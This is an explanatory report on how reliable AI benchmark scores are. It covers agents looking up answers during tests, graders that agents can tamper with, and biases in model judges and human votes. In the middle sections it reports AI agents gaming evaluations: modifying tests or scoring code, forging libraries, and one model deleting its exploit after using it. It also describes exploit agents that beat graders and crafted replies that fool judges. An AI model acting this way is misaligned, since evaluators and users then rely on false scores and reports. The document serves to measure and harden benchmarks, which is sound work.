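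The effect is large enough to change rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with open access, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 77.8% and Opus 4.6 at 76.3%. With the routes closed it scored 71.6%, behind GPT-5.5 at 74.4% and Opus 4.6 at 76.1%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with the companies whose models it tested and prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But the study probably wasn't meant only to embarrass rivals, since its worst result on SWE-Bench Pro was for Cursor's own model, Composer. Jain also writes that the company doesn't treat Composer's ordinary score on that benchmark as reliable.

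Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, had reported a similar problem in May. According to VentureBeat, its audit of SWE-Bench Pro found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each read the answer in the project history supplied with the task in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Most other models ignored the history. If Datacurve reviewed all 90 runs of each model, 12% is only about 11 runs. According to AI Engineer's *Datacurve*, the company also sells training data and benchmarks to AI laboratories.

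For Opus 4.6, Datacurve's result looks inconsistent with Cursor's. If a model reads the answer in 12% of its runs, we might expect its score to drop by more than one point when it can't read the answer. The two companies used different set-ups, which may fully explain the discrepancy. Opus 4.6 may also have read answers to problems it could have solved without them.

### How many of the tasks could the agent have solved anyway?

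In Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, or about 637 passes out of 731 tasks. If it retrieved the answer in 63% of those passes, that is about 401 tasks, or 55 points of the score. Closing the retrieval routes lowered the score by only 14 points, or about 103 tasks. If this didn't affect the other passes, the agent still passed about 298 of the 401, or roughly three quarters, without looking up the answer.

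*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI's revision of its own benchmark, reports that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

A third case is IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Researchers then found that the model had copied the answer from the project's history in 24.4% of its runs. The corrected score was 76.2%.

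| Case | Passes that used the answer | Score lost once corrected or blocked | Share of those passes that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in Cursor's study | 55 points | 14 points | About 74% |
| The frontier model in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 351 tasks (48 points) | 114 tasks (16 points) | 68% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | At most 24 points | 5 points | About 79%, if all the copied runs had passed |

The three results are close. They show that Opus 4.8's score of 87% overstates how well it handles unsolved bugs, but that subtracting every retrieved pass, which would lower the score to 32%, would greatly overcorrect.

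The survival rates are uncertain, partly because an agent doesn't solve the same tasks on every run. Some of the 351 would have failed a second time even with GitHub open. Chance probably isn't the main cause of the failures, though. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also describes a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

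Unfair tests also contribute to the loss, since a copied gold patch always passes them but a correct independent solution may fail. Opus 4.8 may therefore have correctly solved some of the 103 tasks it lost in the second round but failed their tests. Blocking internet access can also cut off documentation that a programmer would normally consult.

An agent that passes a task with every outside route to the answer closed may still have seen the fix in its training data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges this limit. Its best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, resolved 99.4% of the revised tasks with network access only to the model itself. When the network was open, only 32 of its 642 runs had contacted a code-hosting site. Retrieval during the test can't explain the 99.4% score, but the fixes are older than the model, so memorisation might explain part of it.

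### Benchmarks that require a web search

An evaluator can't block internet access on a benchmark such as GAIA, because the task is to search the web. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and many others use GAIA's public questions, whose answers are also online. *MCP-Flow* (2025) describes a filter that deletes words such as "GAIA" and "HuggingFace", the site that hosts GAIA and many other benchmarks, from the agent's searches. This stops the agent from searching for the answers by the benchmark's name, but it can still find a copy by searching for a distinctive phrase from the question.

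*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on six sets of medical questions. In one example, an agent was working through a question when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the answer. It dropped its reasoning and gave that answer. Nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, had answers that could be retrieved from the web. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

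Even so, Wang and colleagues put the effect on scores at no more than 4% because, as with code, agents often get the question right without finding the answer. On MedMCQA, the agent they studied most closely was right on 97.5% of the questions where it found the answer and 84.4% of those where its searches turned up only traces of the benchmark. If the two groups are about equally hard, a leak on a quarter of the questions adds only about three points. The effect could be much larger on a benchmark where agents do badly without the answer.

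Web-search benchmarks also suffer from contamination. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without any tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. Given four attempts at each question, the best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% correctly at least once. Across four benchmarks, including GAIA, the models averaged 38.9%.

*LiveBrowseComp* makes clear that these results don't prove the models had memorised the questions. A model with broad knowledge can guess an obscure film or scientist from a few clues, and four attempts make a lucky guess more likely. But the results do change how to interpret a score. With search, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.8%. Without tools, DeepSeek scored only 20.4%, so search added 49.4 points to its score, compared with 28.5 for MiniMax. A buyer who wants an agent to find new information would probably do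 better with DeepSeek, despite its lower score.

The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. This is good evidence that prior knowledge had raised the models' BrowseComp scores, whether or not any model had seen the questions themselves.

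### When looking things up is part of the job

A programmer who finds a bug in a public library will often check whether a newer version has fixed it, which can save writing a fix from scratch. An agent that does the same is useful to its owner, and Jain accepts that broad access to a project's surroundings is part of the task for some benchmarks.

Whether retrieval counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. One can apply NIST's test of the evaluator's intent by asking whether the same source would exist in the situation the score is supposed to predict. If the user wants the agent to repair new faults in private code, library documentation and discussions of similar bugs would exist, but an accepted fix would not. If the user wants it to keep old software up to date with public fixes, the ability to find the accepted fix is what the benchmark should measure.

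An agent that answers a GAIA question by finding a paper and reading the answer in it has completed the task, but finding the answer in a copy of GAIA shouldn't count, because users' own questions don't come with an answer key. It is less clear whether an answer should count when the agent finds it in a forum post where someone has already solved the same puzzle.

Reporting both an open and a closed score lets readers use the one that fits their purpose. Opus 4.8's open score of 87.1% is a fair estimate of how well it maintains public software whose bugs others have already fixed, while its closed score of 73.0% is closer to how well it handles bugs that no one has fixed yet.

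### What to look for in transcripts

Retrieval is the easier of the two to detect. NIST reviewed its own evaluation logs and found agents reading later versions of a project's code on GitHub, or installing a newer release that already contained the fix. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, it found that GPT-5 had used an online walkthrough to copy the secret text that proves a challenge has been solved. Other signs are a visit to the project's page of accepted changes, a search through commits dated after the issue, and a final patch that matches the human-written one, including its comments.

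For web-search tasks, Wang and colleagues distinguish three signs of increasing seriousness: the search results include a site that hosts the benchmark, a page the agent opens contains the wording of the question, or that page also contains the answer. A result from a hosting site is weak evidence by itself, because the agent may never open it. The agent's next steps are stronger evidence, especially if it abandons a line of reasoning and adopts the answer it has just read.

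Memorised answers leave less obvious signs. The agent may use a name before it has opened any file containing it, mention a release later than the code it is working on, or go directly to one file among thousands. None of these proves memorisation, since a well-informed programmer might do the same, but it is hard to explain in any other way how an agent got an arbitrary detail right.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators use models to review them. NIST found its reviewing models more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with. In NIST's system, each reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can check the passage. The system then combines several reviewers' scores. Models can still miss cases. When Wang and colleagues compared their detector with human judgements on one set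 of questions, every leak it reported was real, but it found only 83.3% of the leaks.

NIST's counts are also lower bounds, with leaked solutions accounting for successes in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs and 0.3% of its Cybench logs. The models were mostly from 2025, and the contrast with the 57% in Cursor's study shows that a clean result for one model and set-up is weak evidence about another. A buyer should ask for a review of the runs behind the score they are relying on, and for a second score with the routes to the answer blocked, because a transcript can show that an agent read the answer but not whether it needed to.

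## Checking whether the system under test can alter its own grade

An agent that has no way to find the answer may still be able to change its own grade. Coding agents need to be able to edit files, install software and run programs, and many benchmarks then run the tests in the same environment where the agent worked. Even if the grader first restores the original test files, it relies on the program that runs the tests, the libraries they load and the file that records the results. The agent could have changed any of these, so the grader may record a pass when the bug is still there.

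An earlier example is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, reports that SWE-Lancer didn't store its test files securely, so an agent could overwrite them and pass every test.

### The Berkeley audits

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, May 2026) showed how common such faults are. The team reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. They built BenchJack, a coding agent that searches a benchmark for these faults, and ran it on ten benchmarks.

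| Flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. | SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get hold of the reference solution during the test. | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Running the agent's input | The grader executes code or text that the agent supplied. | NetArena, AgentBench |
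| Unprotected model judge | An answer can contain instructions that sway the model judge. | None |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right words somewhere. | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring program gives credit without checking what it is meant to check. | MLE-bench |
| Trusting the agent's output | The grader accepts test results or other evidence that the agent could have forged. | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
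| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights. | None |

BenchJack first works out how the benchmark produces a score, then looks for each class of flaw, and finally builds and runs an exploit, a way to pass without doing the task. BenchJack must use the benchmark's official evaluation program and can't modify the benchmark beforehand. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

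BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed 300 of 903 mixed tasks.

The total of 219 flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. Most affect either one task or the whole benchmark, and some can't be exploited on their own. A benchmark with 50 faulty tasks out of 500 may still give a useful score, but a single fault in the shared grading program can let a system forge its result on every task.

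GAIA wasn't among the ten, but the same team had included it in an audit of eight benchmarks in April. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the exploit scored about 98% on GAIA. GAIA has no tests to tamper with, so the most likely weakness is that the answers to its public questions are online.

In the April audit, the exploit scored only 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In May, BenchJack passed all 369 OSWorld tasks. A low exploit score may therefore mean only that the attacker hasn't yet found the best exploit.

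### How often agents do this

The Berkeley results show that a system can get a high score without being able to do the tasks, but they don't show that any system on a leaderboard got its score that way. BenchJack could read the grader's code, and its only aim was to find a way to cheat.

Models are worse at cheating when they can't see the grader. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three leading models only the descriptions of command-line tasks and told them to look for shortcuts. The models found shortcuts in 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). In October an overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, reported them in 409 of 1,860 (22%).

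Both papers report 3,632 successful cheating runs, so they probably differ in how they count tasks that appear in several versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, one reports 13 exploitable tasks out of 89 and the other reports 47. Even 47 out of 89 is far below BenchJack's near-perfect result.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists entries from OpenBlock that had altered time limits or contained encrypted solutions. QuantFlow had uploaded the tests with its agent and said this was an accident, and ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet. None of the known cases on this leaderboard involved an agent tampering with the grader during a run.

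The faults BenchJack found could be seen as ordinary software faults, since few people write a grader expecting an attack, and they change scores only if an agent uses them. Wang and colleagues argue that capable agents find such faults without being told to cheat. They cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs, and an Anthropic report in which a newer model, Mythos Preview, deleted its exploit after using it.

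The 30% figure, which Zhong and colleagues give as 30.4%, is for o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and is not a typical rate. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function. The behaviour includes interfering with grading. NIST quotes METR's observation that models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

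*SWE-Bench Pro V2* provides more recent evidence. With the internet blocked, some agents couldn't download a software library they needed, so they wrote a fake version. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, did so too. Their solutions passed in the environment the agents had used but failed in a clean one. This supports the Berkeley team's claim that agents find such workarounds unprompted, but three tasks out of 642 would have raised Gemini's score by less than half a percentage point.

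### Patching the faults

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the flaws could be patched like ordinary bugs. They had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixing such flaws requires undoing design choices rather than patching bugs.

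They continued patching the four benchmarks where the first repairs had held: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on all four, and zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The paper's summary describes the share as falling from near 100%, which is true of three benchmarks, but AgentBench started at about a third. Zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but a stronger attacker might still find one.

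The sceptic is therefore partly right, since fixing faults one by one can make some benchmarks much safer. SWE-Bench Pro was one of them, although BenchJack had found poor isolation there, so there is no clear distinction between a bug and a bad design. For SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though, the evidence favours changing how the grading works.

### Grading in a clean copy

The main fix is to grade the work in an environment the agent has never used. Scale AI did this for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* because the original grader ran in the agent's own environment and restored the test files but not the other programs, so a simple script could pass without changing any source code.

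The new procedure saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original environment and runs the tests there. Anything the agent altered outside the patch does not carry over, so the forged libraries failed.

Terminal-Bench made a similar change in version 3.0. The agent and the grader now run in separate containers, which are isolated environments that can be created afresh for every run. When the agent finishes, the system copies its output files to the grader's container and keeps a record of them. If the team corrects a test, it can then regrade old work without paying to run the agent again.

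The reference solution and the hidden tests must also stay out of the agent's reach, because a clean copy doesn't help if it contains the answer. The grader should also treat everything it receives from the agent as untrusted. It should check that a submission has the expected form, never run it with the grader's own permissions, and compute the score itself instead of reading it from a file the agent could have written.

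Coding benchmarks can't follow this last rule completely, because the tests have to run the agent's code, and a patch that contains a forgery brings it into the clean copy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges this and also inspects the patches and transcripts for signs of forgery.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much moving the grader to a separate environment reduces cheating on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They told strong models to cheat, first with the original graders, then with the separated graders, and finally after further automatic repairs. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

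| What the attacker had | Original grader | Separate grader | After further repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guide to publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Only the instruction to cheat | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the agent from the grader blocked most of the known exploits but made almost no difference when the attacker could read the grader's code. An attacker who knows exactly what the tests check can submit files made to pass them as ordinary output. The automatic separation was also permissive at first, typically copying the agent's whole working folder to the grader.

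Agents don't normally see the grader's code, so the last row is a severe test. But an agent could plausibly know the grader's code for a public benchmark, since it could look the code up if it had web access, and the model may have seen it in training.

The further repairs came from a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which alternated between attacking the grader and fixing it for up to 15 rounds. In a task based on an Astropy bug, the first repair passed only the file that needed fixing to the grader. The attacker found other ways to cheat, which took several more repairs to block. In the final evaluation, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to cheat on this task, but succeeded in all three against a version that had been repaired only once, based on attacks collected beforehand.

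Stricter grading can also reject honest work. When Opus 5 was trying to solve the tasks properly, it succeeded 93.1% of the time with the original graders and 91.2% after the repairs. Zeng and colleagues had checked each repair against known good solutions and had a model solve the task afresh. When the repairs were not checked, the success rate for honest attempts fell to 71.2%.

One rejected repair accepted all 11 stored solutions to its task but failed a new, correct solution because it stopped an extra file that the solution needed from reaching the grader. A benchmark maker who reports a fall in cheating should therefore also report whether correct, honest solutions still pass.

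### Two scores to ask for

Most buyers can't audit a grader, but they can ask for the score of an agent that does nothing, which should be 0%, and the score of the reference solution, which should be 100%. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an empty patch fails all 642 tasks and the reference patch passes all of them.

Each check measures one of the error rates in the formula *s* = *t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b* from the first section. An agent that does nothing gets no task right, so *t* is 0 and its score is *b*, the rate at which the grader wrongly passes empty work. The reference solution is right on every task, so *t* is 1 and its score is 1 − *a*, where *a* is the rate at which the grader rejects it.

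Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers run the do-nothing check, and they treat any task that gives credit for an empty response as faulty. Such credit inflates low scores the most. Suppose an agent that does nothing scores 10%, and the grader passes other failed work at the same rate but never rejects correct work. A system that scores 15% then solved less than 6% of the tasks, while one that scores 90% solved about 89%.

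A reference score below 100% points to a different kind of fault, such as missing software, an unreliable test or a program that misreads the results. Any of these could also make an agent's correct solution fail.

Failing either check is a good reason to distrust a benchmark, but passing both is only weak evidence that it is secure. The do-nothing check measures *b* only for empty work, and *b* may be very different for an agent that tampers with the grader. Every SWE-bench task has a fail-to-pass test, so an empty patch should fail and the reference should pass almost by construction, yet BenchJack still got a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified. The reference check also misses some faults, because a test that requires the human developer's choice of function name will always pass the human fix.

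A buyer worried about tampering should ask whether grading ran in a clean copy of the environment and how an agent scored when told to cheat. Terminal-Bench 3.0 includes runs by a cheating agent in its review of each task.

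## Checking scores given by model judges and by human votes

An MT-Bench score is only as reliable as the model that gives the ratings. An evaluator can check a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The evaluator can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and see whether the verdict changes. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, needs similar checks.

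### How a judge compares two answers

Zheng and colleagues had the judge rate single replies and also tried pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison shows small differences more clearly, but the number of model pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five models to 45 with ten. Two later benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, avoid this growth by comparing every model with one fixed reference model.

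The MT-Bench team tested GPT-4 as a judge by comparing its judgments with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The common claim that model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from this result.

The 85% agreement rate covers only the clearer cases. Of 1,343 first-turn comparisons, 859 remained after the team dropped those where GPT-4 or the human voter called a tie, or where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Across all 1,343, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. These figures imply that GPT-4 and the human voter agreed on only about a third of the excluded comparisons.

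Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models, from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Most people consult a ranking to choose between similar models, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

### Tests for position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each judge model the pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the questions and favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. An early Claude model favoured the first answer on 75%. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even a person might struggle to choose between them.

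The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a win only if the same answer wins twice, and a tie otherwise. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. A tie is always wrong on such a set, whereas a judge that is given only one order and always picks the first answer is right about half the time by luck. The lower figure may therefore better reflect how well GPT-4o can identify the better answer.

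*Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and the Claude model gave itself a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues didn't conclude whether the models show self-preference, because they had little data and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

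Model judges can also miss mistakes. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, and in one case it could solve the problem when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six. Having it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced them to three.

### Why raw agreement misleads

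Two raters can often agree by chance. Suppose a model judge and a human compare answers from a strong model and a weak one, and each prefers the strong model's answer 82.4% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick the strong model in 68% of comparisons and both pick the weak one in 3%, so they would agree 71% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

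κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two raters in the example agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which is just under half of the possible improvement over chance. If the two models had been evenly matched, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa is therefore also hard to interpret without knowing what the raters were comparing.

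In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied this measure to 21 judge models in a study of about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below raw agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about a third on MT-Bench. But 85% agreement with a third expected by chance would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 figures that include ties, 66% agreement with 33% expected by chance, give a kappa of 0.49, close to the new results. Soumik counted ties in both measures, and the gap for the best judge was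 only 16 points (71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549).

A kappa of 0.49 may also be about as high as one can expect on MT-Bench, since two humans agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. By this measure, GPT-4 predicted a person's vote about as well as another person did. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the judge is worse than a human rater, though the 85% figure makes the votes look more predictable than they are.

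Norman and colleagues also tested the judges on JudgeBench, where each pair of answers has an objectively correct choice, and on RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. Some judges' rankings changed by up to 15 places between benchmarks (the abstract gives 14). Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Much of this movement occurs because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close together. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 84.8% of MT-Bench comparisons and Llama on 84.1%, but on JudgeBench Opus was right 95.6% of the time and Llama 66.4%. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, but their kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61. Agreement with people's preferences is therefore poor evidence that a judge can tell whether an answer is correct. Norman and colleagues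 switched off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason before answering may do better.

### Length and formatting in newer judges

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models. On this evidence, the strong preference for padding that some judges showed in 2023 has disappeared. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring length.

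The measure could also miss a judge's bias towards padding if the longer answers in the sample happened to be worse, because the two effects could cancel out and leave no overall correlation. To separate length from quality, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair of original and expanded answers a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Soumik calculated a similar score for markdown (the headings, bullet points and bold type that chatbots often use) by comparing formatted and plain versions of the same content.

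| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for padded text | Soumik: preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies used the same five models, so the differences must come from the tests. Verbosity bias can no longer be assumed in every judge, but a near-zero correlation on MT-Bench doesn't rule it out. The judges also responded to content. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

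Formatting had a larger effect than padding on four of the five judges. If two models gave equally good answers, a bias of +0.68 would give the one that used markdown 84% of the points, counting a tie as half. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. That gap is large, but two people are too few to settle what readers in general prefer, and some of the bias could be a real preference for text that is easier to read. Telling the judge to reason step by step lowered Claude's bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

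### Running the same judge again

A model judge can also give the same answer different scores on different runs. Evaluators try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each under these conditions on the same stored answers from ten models.

The chance that two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts on a comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. It was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on seven in eight comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Haiku's low figure may partly reflect stored verdicts, since Ayyagari didn't prevent the cloud service from returning them.

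Most of these changes cancelled out over hundreds of questions. Gemini's top one, top three and top five contained the same models in every run, although two closely matched models lower down sometimes swapped places. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Replacing the judge changed the scores more than running the same judge again. The average MT-Bench score for the same ten models was 9.58 with Gemini as the judge and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

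Ayyagari also tested 15 expected orderings of models, based on developers' product tiers, model generations, public leaderboards and, in two cases, personal judgement. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Because these orderings were expectations rather than published results on the three benchmarks, the study doesn't show that half of published rankings are wrong. In one failed case, Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked it below. This looks like self-preference, but the judges may instead have differed in how they treated answers that a length limit had cut off.

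A judge's verdicts can be repeatable and still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench but also had the strongest position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the answers.

### Empty and irrelevant replies

The biases described so far affect honest answers, but model judges can also be deliberately misled. A separate team, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same irrelevant reply to every question could get an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench's first turn, with GPT-4 as the judge. The best real models scored about 9 on MT-Bench at the time. The reply had to be designed to mislead the judge, so an honest but weak model wouldn't get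 such scores by accident. Replies that merely praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on the latest judges, and the related evidence is mixed. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked replies containing only punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time, and that o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were also vulnerable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried 15 kinds of attack and found that a judge's resistance depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

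More recent models are better on average, but not every new release is an improvement. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) used 22 models as referees in a role-playing game and added persuasive language to players' requests. GPT-5 failed 14.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 18.2% and GPT-5.5 7.2%, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed 3.1%. Resisting a player's rhetoric is easier than resisting a reply built to attack the judge, so even a 3.1% failure rate does not show that the 2024 trick, or a new version of it, would fail today.

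### Ratings from human votes

On Chatbot Arena, a user types any question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Zheng and colleagues collected about 30,000 votes in the first month. Because users bring their own questions, there is no fixed set of answers to memorise.

The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength. If two models have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the predicted probability that A wins a vote is

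P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that best explain all the votes together, so it can compare two models that have never been paired if both have been paired with others. However, each model gets a single rating for all uses, so one that is excellent at programming and poor at writing letters may get the same rating as one that is fairly good at both. The ratings also depend on what visitors happen to ask.

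A vote records which answer a person preferred. Voters can see whether an answer is clear and follows their instructions, but many can't tell whether a cited paper exists, a medical claim is true or a long program works in unusual cases. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer will struggle to judge whether a response is correct. Collecting more votes reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most voters make.

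Individual votes are also hard to predict when both models are good. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human votes on English questions from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), using the 20 models with the most votes. Kappa was only 0.08 to 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 questions in English and French themselves, their kappa was about 0.2, so the low figures reflect differences in taste and noisy votes as well as bad judging. Rankings of the 20 models agreed better, with a correlation of about 0.7 for most judges, though the margins of error were wide.

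Voters may also reward length and formatting. Arena's style adjustment adds terms to the rating model for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and estimates their effects together with the models' strengths. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, odds of 1.5 to 1, but always writes longer answers. If the extra length multiplies A's odds of winning by 1.22, the adjusted odds are 1.5/1.22, or about 1.23 to 1. We would then expect A to win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long.

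AlpacaEval makes a similar adjustment for length, and Ayyagari's results show that this can change which model wins. Without the adjustment, all three judges with AlpacaEval results ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Once Ayyagari allowed for length, the winner depended on the judge and the method of adjustment. The smaller Qwen3-Next-80B also beat Qwen3-235B while giving longer answers, but it still led after both adjustments.

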